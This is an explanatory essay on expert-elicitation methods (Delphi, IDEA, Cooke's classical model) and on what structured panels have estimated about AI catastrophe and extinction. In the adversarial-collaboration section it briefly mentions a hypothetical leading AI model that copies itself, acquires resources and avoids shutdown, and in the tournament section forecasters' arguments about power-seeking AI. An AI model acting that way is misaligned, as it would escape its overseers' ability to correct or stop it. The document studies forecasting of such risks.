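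IDEA's panellists don't have to agree. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described Delphi's aim as the most reliable consensus a group could reach, though in practice RAND treated some remaining disagreement as normal. Hanea and colleagues object that nobody can check or reproduce a consensus reached through discussion, since it leaves no record of how much each view counted. Such a consensus may also be artificial. In IDEA, a junior panellist can lose an argument to a famous professor and still keep her own estimate, because the second answer is private. The discussion does remove some anonymity, since people often reveal their first estimates when they defend them.

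### Whether later rounds improve accuracy

In 1968 RAND ran a series of experiments on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students answered questions taken from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Dalkey reports that after one round of feedback the group median improved on 89 questions, got worse on 51 and stayed the same on 80. When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time. That is well above chance, but he thought the gain in accuracy was small compared with how much the answers converged.

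His explanation is that the students who kept their first answers were, on average, more accurate than those who changed them. When the less accurate students move towards the group, the group's average improves, even if nobody has learned anything. This may not happen on an AI panel. The students who kept their guesses about telephones probably knew something, but an AI researcher may keep her estimate only because she has already announced her p(doom). If the panellists who keep their estimates are no better informed than the rest, this mechanism won't make the average more accurate.

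Most of the gain may come from thinking about the questions a second time, not from the feedback. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) describes an earlier experiment in which a control group answered twenty almanac questions twice without seeing anyone's first answers, including their own. On all but two questions, the control group converged about as much as the people who had received feedback, and its second answers were just as accurate. More rounds didn't help in another experiment, where answers were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth, perhaps because the students were tired.

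Sackman, also at RAND, concluded in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Later comparisons have been more favorable to Delphi. Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, tallied studies that compared Delphi with other ways of using a group. Delphi beat a plain average of separate answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it won in five, lost in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

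A tally of wins counts a narrow win the same as a large one. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from what RAND intended. Armstrong (1999), introducing their review, adds that the few validation studies often omit the conditions, so it's hard to tell which parts of the procedure matter.

The most detailed test of IDEA took place on the Great Barrier Reef. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, recruited 76 people with varying knowledge of the reef, split them at random into eight groups and asked them to predict things like sea temperature and the density of coral-eating starfish. Monitoring programmes later supplied the answers to 13 questions. Among the 58 people who completed both rounds:

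| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical group's error score (0 is perfect) | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Share of true answers inside the typical group's 80% ranges | 69% | 77% |

After revision, the error score fell by about an eighth, and the typical group's ranges contained one more true answer. When individuals changed a best guess, they typically improved it about two times in three. Groups improved theirs only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Averaging mattered more than revising. In round 2, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. Small groups were enough, since pooling all 58 people did no better than a typical group of five to nine.

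Hemming and colleagues had no control group, so these gains could again come from thinking twice. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment that addresses this doubt. People answered every question alone at the start and again at the end, but discussed only some of them in between. They had the same chance to reconsider all their answers, and it was discussion that improved the second ones. This is in tension with RAND's results, in which anonymous questionnaires beat face-to-face groups on 13 of 20 questions. One difference is that RAND had told its face-to-face groups to reach a consensus if they could. Discussion followed by private answers, as in IDEA, seems the better choice, though none of these experiments included questions about anything as remote as extinction.

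### Telling good convergence from bad

Dalkey wrote that when nobody can check the answer, all one can say is that opinions converge. A panel on extinction is in that position, so its organisers need to know why the panellists' answers converged.

Sometimes panellists discover that they were answering different questions. This shows up as a few very large revisions on one question, with comments about what the question meant. In the reef study, one participant cut an estimate of starfish density from 60 to 0.6 after the discussion; the true figure was 0.14. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models as panellists and found a systematic gap between their panel and a human one on a ransomware question. They traced the gap to an ambiguity in the assumptions and got consistent answers after rewording the question. This kind of convergence is useful, but it shouldn't make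 anyone more confident about the subject itself, because the disagreement it removes was only about what the question meant.

When a good argument persuades panelists, by contrast, their answers move mainly in one direction, some cross the old median, and the movement starts only after the argument has circulated. Their written reasons change too. If panelist C goes from 1% to 3% and now mentions food supply, she has probably learned something from panelist I.

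Conformity pulls answers inward from both ends, moving the most extreme ones furthest, while the median and people's reasons stay the same. Round 2 of the invented panel fits this pattern, but that doesn't prove conformity, because people who reconsider a wild guess on their own also tend to end up nearer the middle. Dalkey's control group helps to separate the two explanations. The middle half of the second answers fell inside the middle half of the first on all twenty questions with feedback, but on only thirteen without it.

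The later RAND experiments offer the clearest evidence that revising in rounds can do harm. Dalkey found that the group's median influenced students' second answers much more than the truth did. In round 1, a narrow spread was a fair sign of a small error. In round 2, the error was larger for any given spread, and he concluded that the students had converged too much. Readers who see only a Delphi panel's final range will therefore tend to be overconfident, which is a good reason to publish the first-round results alongside the final ones.

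IDEA may suffer less from conformity. The reef participants typically changed only three of their 13 best guesses, so if anything they were too attached to their first answers. Heavy conformity should also make answers within a group more strongly correlated after discussion. Hanea and colleagues report that in a forecasting tournament on world events, the correlation was about the same after discussion as before it.

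A panel on AI could run its own test. The organisers would split eighteen demographers at random into two groups of nine and show each group only its own answers. If the groups start at 1% and 6%, and each closes in on its own starting median, the members are probably copying one another. If both end up near 4%, they have more likely found the same reasons. (The test isn't perfect, since one group might contain the only person who knows the decisive fact.)

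### Panels drawn from several fields

Experts from different fields often use the same words differently. To an AI researcher, an "agent" is a program that acts on its own, while a biosecurity specialist may take it to mean a pathogen. "Containment" could mean a sealed computer system, a quarantine or the concrete building round a reactor. Two of the reef questions were ambiguous and produced wildly different answers, even though the agencies that collect the data had checked the wording and most of the participants were ecologists. A panel on AI that mixes fields should expect more confusion. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, an IDEA exercise on AI and human enhancement, brought together 33 people from fields that included philosophy, neuroscience and military affairs. The exercise sought agreement only on technical terms, which seems right.

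An epidemiologist may defer to AI researchers even on how a virus spreads, because AI catastrophe seems to be the AI researchers' subject. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* recommends removing names from the charts that panellists see, to limit the influence of seniority and reputation. But a written reason about "optimisation pressure" still reveals its author's field, so the facilitator should put the reasons into plain words before passing them on. The organisers can also check whose estimates moved. If every epidemiologist moves towards the AI researchers on a question about epidemics, and no AI researcher moves towards the epidemiologists, the panel has probably deferred to the wrong people.

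Status is a poor guide to accuracy. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy, and the best performers were not among those their peers had recommended. This doesn't show that knowledge is useless, since nearly all the participants had some relevant background. Dalkey also found that self-ratings didn't predict how well an individual would do, but the more confident members, taken together, usually did slightly better than the whole group.

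The hardest case is a panel that splits by profession. In a few early Delphi exercises, the answers gathered around two values, as if two schools of thought had formed. Suppose six AI researchers answer 40% and five epidemiologists answer 1%. The median is 40%, but replacing one researcher with an epidemiologist who also answers 1% would drop it to 1%. The rule about defending outlying answers also fails, because the middle half of the answers stretches from 1% to 40%. No answer falls outside that range, so nobody has to give reasons on the question where they matter most. Organisers of a mixed panel should ask everyone for reasons from the start and show the individual answers as well as the summary.

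A gap that wide may mean that the two professions have pictured different machines. The organisers can then split the question in two, asking first about a system that does the work of fifty specialists and then about one far more capable than all of humanity. If the two professions give similar answers to each question, their disagreement was about which system they had in mind. If their answers still differ, the panel should report both groups of answers with their reasons, because none of the eleven members believes the average of about 22%.

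## What structured panels have said about AI catastrophe

The largest Delphi study of AI risk so far, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. Its panel also remained split over the worst outcomes. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years. In three other exercises, all run by the Forecasting Research Institute, estimates of the probability of global catastrophe or extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.12% to 20%. Much of the variation comes from differences in what each exercise counted as a catastrophe.

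### The MIT Delphi study

The research team was based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. Panellists needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. The team invited 826 people found through its own database and other panellists' recommendations, and 163 took part. Roughly 110 more came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities. Nine people worked at leading AI companies, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes also took part, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. All three rounds were completed by 214 people.

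The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI-assisted weapons. Experts said which risks they knew about and rated only those. 163 people claimed expertise in the lack of transparency of AI systems, 120 in dangerous capabilities and only 34 in environmental harm. This is a sensible way to match people to questions, but it relies on experts to assess their own expertise, and self-rated expertise didn't predict accuracy in the reef study of the IDEA protocol.

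For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for a scenario in which organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how close it is to the truth.

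| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge | Business as usual | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had estimates of 10% or more. With safeguards, five stayed above 10%: the first two in the table, plus power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

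The 21.5% covers several kinds of harm besides mass deaths. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, a power failure across several countries, a "total surveillance state" or any of several other harms. MIT FutureTech's published instructions required experts who expected several kinds of harm to use the highest level that any of those harms reached, so an episode that killed nobody but cost more than $100 billion would count as catastrophic. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) printed the definition, but its list puts the 21.5% next to the words "mass harm" and "weapons development", and many readers will have pictured deaths.

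The panellists' written comments show how a risk can count as catastrophic without anything like a disaster. One expert on discrimination by AI systems thought it would be hard to keep the damage under $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, which meets the threshold for catastrophe if losses add up from year to year, as the wording of the question seems to allow. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks were doing more than $10 billion of damage a year. They accept that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that harms at the different thresholds may not be equally bad. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

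Another oddity is that none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, even with safeguards. The list includes toxic content and the mistreatment of AI systems, and the harm scale had no suitable category for the mistreatment. One panellist wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years but still gave it a small probability. People who have to spread points over five boxes tend to put some in each, so part of that 5% may result from the form's design.

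Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel is probably biased. Its members are specialists in AI risk with no tested record as forecasters. Those who volunteered may be more worried than their colleagues, and they rated only their own areas, where their concern may be greatest. In the study's defence, Saeri and colleagues report that the panel's judgements agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a lenient test for a figure of 21.5%, because any platform forecast above about 2% would pass it.

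After three rounds, experts mostly agreed that substantial harm was likely but still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The survey filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which saved effort but made keeping them the easiest choice. Saeri and colleagues suggest that an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, might resolve the disagreement that their Delphi could not. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried two versions of this, with discouraging results.

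### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first attempt, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts and for writing persuasive arguments.

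The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The figures of 6% and 1% that sometimes appear in discussions of the tournament are for extinction from any cause. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's view, even though both had an incentive to share their best arguments.

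Superforecasters who doubted that AI would kill everyone often argued that some people would be hard to reach. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand live in uncontacted groups. They reasoned that an AI seeking power would gain little by hunting such people down, and that a weapon aimed at cities would miss them. Forecasters who gave higher estimates pointed to engineered pathogens, and to armed forces that might adopt AI without understanding it. These claims fall within demography, epidemiology and military studies, but participants in the tournament mostly used them to argue for or against a single probability.

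Some participants later complained about the quality of the debate. One thought only about a third of his team had joined in, and a superforecaster thought the organisers should have focused the discussion on a few decisive questions instead of spreading it over 59. Recruitment may also have widened the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement takes AI risk very seriously, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which may have anchored the experts' answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters saw the same list and gave far lower estimates.

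A follow-up survey suggests where the two groups disagreed. The organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be AI that could cheaply replace human labour. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the main results because only some participants replied, including just over twenty experts.) The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it. Most of the disagreement therefore remained when both groups took the technology for granted, so it must concern what happens after someone builds it.

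The two groups disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both gave AI the largest share. The forecasts are now old, since the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody knows how much the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate reflected doubts about technology that has since arrived.

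### An adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the institute ran another study with fewer people, this time only on AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical. The worried participants were all domain experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

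The participants forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

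Poor engagement explains the disagreement less convincingly here than it did for the tournament, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have produced agreement.

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

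A tenfold rise sounds like a route to agreement, but the sceptics hardly expected it to happen. A consistent forecaster's current estimate is the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. If x is a sceptic's estimate after the answer "no", then

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%,

and x is about 0.09%. In the case that she considers 99% likely, she would scarcely move. For a typical pair with one person from each side, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. It would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

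Other cruxes mattered to only one side. The worried group's estimates depended on progress in alignment research and on whether major powers would go to war, which might set off a race to build more powerful AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Much-debated topics such as AI's near-term effect on the economy were weak cruxes for both groups. One of the more informative questions was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds by 2030. Participants may have reasonably assumed that their peers would change their minds only because of new evidence, or they may have been conforming, and it is impossible to tell from the study which.

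The two sides were much closer over a thousand-year period. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad in that time. But the worried group's median forecast for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some of the difference seems to come from general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

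A rough calculation shows where in a chain of links the two sides parted. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100 (88% among the worried, 90% among the sceptics). The organisers also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group said 32% and the sceptics 1%. Suppose nearly all of that risk comes from AI, and nearly every existential catastrophe would begin with deaths on that scale. Dividing the final medians by these figures then gives each side's implied chance that such a disaster would become an existential catastrophe:

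| Part of the chain | Worried | Sceptical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% | about 1 |
| More than 60% of humanity dies | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| That disaster becomes an existential catastrophe | 63% | 12% | 5 |
| **Existential catastrophe** | **20%** | **0.12%** | **about 170** |

The first row is one condition for the second, and the second row's figures already account for it. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, because the median forecaster may differ between questions. The two sides may also agree less on the first row than their figures suggest, since they may have pictured different systems, and some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities before it could do severe harm. Even so, the two sides disagree most about the middle of the chain, which covers how an AI system could do such damage and whether governments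 would stop it.

### Slow and rapid progress in the LEAP panel

The institute's most recent figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Participants estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe under two scenarios. In the first, progress is slow, and by 2030 AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the second, progress is rapid, and by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

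In the slow world, the median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid world, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

Splitting the question like this makes the estimates easier to update. Someone who gives the rapid world a 60% chance and the slow world 40%, ignoring anything in between, gets 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8% by 2100. If she decides after seeing the next year's progress that the rapid world is 80% likely, she gets 8.4% without questioning the experts again. The tournament's 3% can't be updated this way because each forecaster's assumptions about progress are mixed into it.

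The experts also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid world this was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed two-thirds of it to AI. In the slow world AI's share was about 30%. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others counted nuclear war or a pandemic as a separate danger even in a world where AI is widespread. If terrorists used an AI system to help design a virus, the first group would presumably attribute the catastrophe to AI and the second might not. Unless a panel agrees in advance on which catastrophes to attribute to AI, its estimates will reflect disagreements about attribution as well as risk.

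### The thresholds side by side

The outcomes in these four exercises run from an accident with 50 deaths to the end of the species.

| Exercise | What counts | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, harm event | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| MIT Delphi, dangerous capabilities | More than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | September 2030 | 21.5% under business as usual, 12% with safeguards |
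| LEAP, catastrophe | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Experts 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Tournament, catastrophe | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13% |
| Adversarial collaboration | AI causes extinction or a collapse that lasts a million years | 2100 | Worried group 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
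| Tournament, extinction | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the MIT study's threshold for deaths. For a date near that study's deadline, LEAP's experts put the probability of a catastrophe on the larger scale at 0.08% to 1%, and Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. A newspaper could therefore cite a structured panel for either a one-in-five chance of catastrophe by 2030 or a chance of less than one in a hundred.

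The disagreement between experts and superforecasters also grows with the size of the disaster. On LEAP's small harm event, the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts. In the tournament, according to Karger, the experts gave a 20% chance that some cause would kill 10% of humanity by 2100 and the superforecasters gave 9%, a ratio of about two. The ratio was six for extinction from any cause and eight for extinction from AI. The questions, people and years differ, so this is only suggestive. But it fits the adversarial collaboration, where the gap was also smaller for the death of 60% of humanity than for an existential catastrophe. Both groups seem to expect AI to do serious harm but disagree about how far it would go.

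### Whether the MIT and LEAP figures fit together

LEAP's forecasts for its small harm event provide a check on the MIT study's 21.5%. The LEAP experts' median probability of such an event by the end of 2050 was 62%, and they gave a 25% chance that, if it happened, it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15.5% by 2031. The same calculation for superforecasters gives 17.5%.

On deaths and money alone, LEAP's event should be much more likely than the MIT study's, because its threshold is 50 deaths rather than a million and both studies use the same sum of money. Yet the MIT figure is higher, and it covers only one of 24 risks. The chance that at least one of the 24 causes a catastrophe must be higher still, unless the catastrophes always occur together, which is hard to believe. The five risks in the first table certainly aren't independent, since an AI-designed weapon could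 belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If they were, the chance of at least one catastrophe among them would be 63%, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate any such joint probability.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. The MIT experts could count a surveillance state or the collapse of democracy as a catastrophe, while LEAP's question covered only deaths and damage. LEAP asked about a single event, whereas the MIT wording could include losses that build up over five years. The MIT experts also gave the 21.5% figure on the assumption that nobody adds new safeguards, while LEAP's panel was forecasting what will actually happen. With safeguards, the MIT figure falls to 12%, which is below LEAP's 15.5%, though it still concerns just one risk.

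The MIT experts' 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is a mean, and the median could be much lower. If three-quarters of the experts had answered 8% and the rest 62%, the mean would be 21.5% and the median 8%. The real answers may not have been so lopsided, but in the AI Impacts survey the mean for extinction was also about three times the median. The MIT team has published its data, so anyone can work out the medians.

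The MIT panel grouped all catastrophic outcomes into one category, so its data can't separate deaths from financial losses or lost freedom. The two studies are compatible if much of the 21.5% reflects financial or political harm, or if a minority of very worried experts pulled up the average. Otherwise, the panels disagree, and the MIT panel is much more pessimistic. In any case, the 21.5% can't serve as an estimate of the chance that AI will kill a million people, let alone cause extinction.

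### Links and weights

None of these exercises asked experts from different fields to judge different links in the same chain of events. The MIT study grouped its experts by specialism, but each group judged a different risk from beginning to end. An expert on weapons and cyberattacks had to decide for herself how capable AI would become by 2030, who would misuse it, whether the authorities would stop them and how much harm would follow. In the five-link chain described earlier, those questions would go to at least three panels.

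The tournament put people from several fields on the same teams, which was an advance on surveying one profession, but each person still forecast the whole outcome. LEAP came closest to separating the links when it asked what would follow from slow or rapid progress. This set the first link apart, but the same forecasters still judged all the later ones together. The adversarial collaboration also used conditional questions, but its purpose was to find out which ones would change people's minds, and it didn't ask anyone to supply the missing steps.

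The exercises also did not weight experts by tested accuracy. The MIT study averaged everyone's answers equally, and the other three reported the median of each group. Superforecasters had a tested record, but it was used to assign them to a group, not to weight their individual forecasts. The experts did not have to pass a comparable test. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's participants only long after it had published their forecasts for 2100. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

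The MIT team could have tested its experts with very little extra work. In the autumn of 2025, for example, nobody knew how much money Americans would report losing to cybercrime that year. The FBI later put the total at nearly $21 billion, about double the 2022 figure. If the 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks had each given a range for that total and for ten or so similar quantities, the team would have known before publication whose ranges tended to contain the true answer, and could have given those experts' views on catastrophe more weight.

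## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by tested accuracy

In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that relies on tests like the one the MIT team could have run. Experts answer the questions of interest and about ten calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst scores the calibration answers and gives experts who score better more weight in the final estimate. Cooke named this the classical model by analogy with classical hypothesis testing, because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis to test against the correct answers.

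The method has a long record outside AI. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists studies that applied it to nuclear safety, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets. Scientists also relied on it during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

### Three numbers per question

An expert usually describes her uncertainty about a quantity with three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second (the median) and a 95% chance of being below the third.

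For example, two hypothetical experts might be asked to estimate the FBI's total for cybercrime losses in 2025, which was nearly $21 billion. Expert A answers $14 billion, $18 billion and $26 billion. Expert B answers $16 billion, $18 billion and $20 billion. The true total lies inside A's range and above B's.

One miss doesn't make B a bad judge, since even a perfectly calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss one time in ten. The analyst therefore looks at all ten questions. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst counts how many true values fell into each interval:

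| | Below the 5% quantile | 5% quantile to median | Median to 95% quantile | Above the 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected out of ten | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

B's 90% ranges missed the truth six times out of ten, so he is badly overconfident.

### Statistical accuracy

To measure the mismatch between the expected and actual counts, the analyst calculates

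2N Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell into an interval, and p is the probability the expert gave it. The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. A perfect match gives zero. For Expert A the result is

20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)] ≈ 0.89,

and for Expert B it is about 15.0.

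If an expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent of each other, this statistic roughly follows a standard curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The analyst uses the curve to find how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. That frequency, a p-value, is the expert's statistical accuracy. It is 0.83 for A and 0.002 for B. (Studies that ask for five quantiles have six intervals and use five degrees of freedom.)

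A's pattern gets the highest possible score on ten questions. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true values, with five above her medians and five below, would score only 0.55, because 90% ranges that always contain the true value are probably a little too wide.

### Information

An expert could achieve good statistical accuracy with ranges too wide to be useful. The information score measures how concentrated her distributions are compared with a flat background distribution. For each question, the background covers the smallest interval that contains every panellist's numbers and the true value, extended by a tenth of its width at each end. If those values ran from $5 billion to $45 billion for a question about cybercrime, the background would run from $1 billion to $49 billion.

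The score for one question is Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability the expert gives an interval and r is the share of the background that the interval takes up. A puts 90% of the probability in her two middle intervals, which cover a quarter of the background, and scores about 1.0. B puts the same 90% in a twelfth of the background and scores about 1.9. B scored higher on cybercrime even though he was wrong, because the score depends only on how concentrated his probability is. An expert's overall information score is the average over all the calibration questions.

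### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy multiplied by information, as long as her statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off. Below the cut-off the weight is zero. Suppose A's information score averages 1 over the ten questions and B's averages 2. Before any cut-off, the weights are:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.002 |
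| Information | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| Weight | 99.6% | 0.4% |

B's narrower ranges hardly help him. Cooke (2022) explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that this is by design. Information scores on a panel typically differ by less than a factor of three, whereas statistical accuracy differs by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by being more confident.

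The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for each question of interest. The same weights could combine the experts' probabilities for a link in a chain. If A gives link 4 a 2% chance and B gives it 10%, equal weighting produces 6% and performance weighting produces 2.03%.

The analyst usually chooses the cut-off by trying every possible value. Each value leaves a different set of experts with some weight, and the analyst scores their combined distribution on the calibration questions as if it came from one more expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off that gives the highest score. According to Cooke, this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Analysts who don't want that can fix the cut-off at 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that every expert keeps some weight.

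Cooke tried dropping the cut-off and searching for whichever weights made the combination score best, but on real panels these weights often bore little relation to how well each expert had done. Such a search could also tempt experts to adjust their answers to steer the result. With the cut-off, an expert gets the highest expected score in the long run only by stating what she really believes. The neutrality criterion requires this, although ten questions are too few to guarantee it.

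These weights are global, so an expert has the same weight on every question. Many analysts prefer item weights, which use a separate information score for each question. An epidemiologist who knows little about power grids can then give wide ranges on grid questions and lose influence only on those. This works only if she recognises what she doesn't know. Cooke mentions anecdotal evidence that item weights perform better as experts get more training.

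For a panel on extinction, giving all the weight to one or two people would be hard to defend in public. Cooke replies that the smaller group already captures what the experts given no weight had to offer, and that the study still records their reasons. The first point may be true of volcanologists whose estimates overlap. But if the only expert given weight on link 4 says 1% and the nine others say 20%, the nine estimates have no effect on the result, even if the appendix records them.

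### The record on real panels

The best evidence for the method comes from studies that organisations commissioned for their own purposes. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed 33 of these from 2006 to 2015, on subjects including invasive carp in Lake Erie and terrorism. When they scored the combined distributions on the same questions that had set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 studies. Its combined score (statistical accuracy times information) was typically 3.4 times that of equal weighting.

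The exception was a four-person panel on child health insurance in Nebraska. Performance weighting needs at least one good expert, and this panel had none. The expert with the highest combined score had a statistical accuracy of just 0.03.

Experts with good statistical accuracy are fairly rare. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that in the later data only 133 of 516 experts, about a quarter, had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, though most panels had one or two such experts. All the experts were answering questions from their own fields, so the result is a reason not to take a specialist's stated probability of AI catastrophe at face value.

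Equal weighting can work well even when the individual experts are overconfident. If they disagree, their narrow ranges fall in different places, and averaging their distributions produces a broad one that often contains the truth. The equal-weight combination had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in only one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies.

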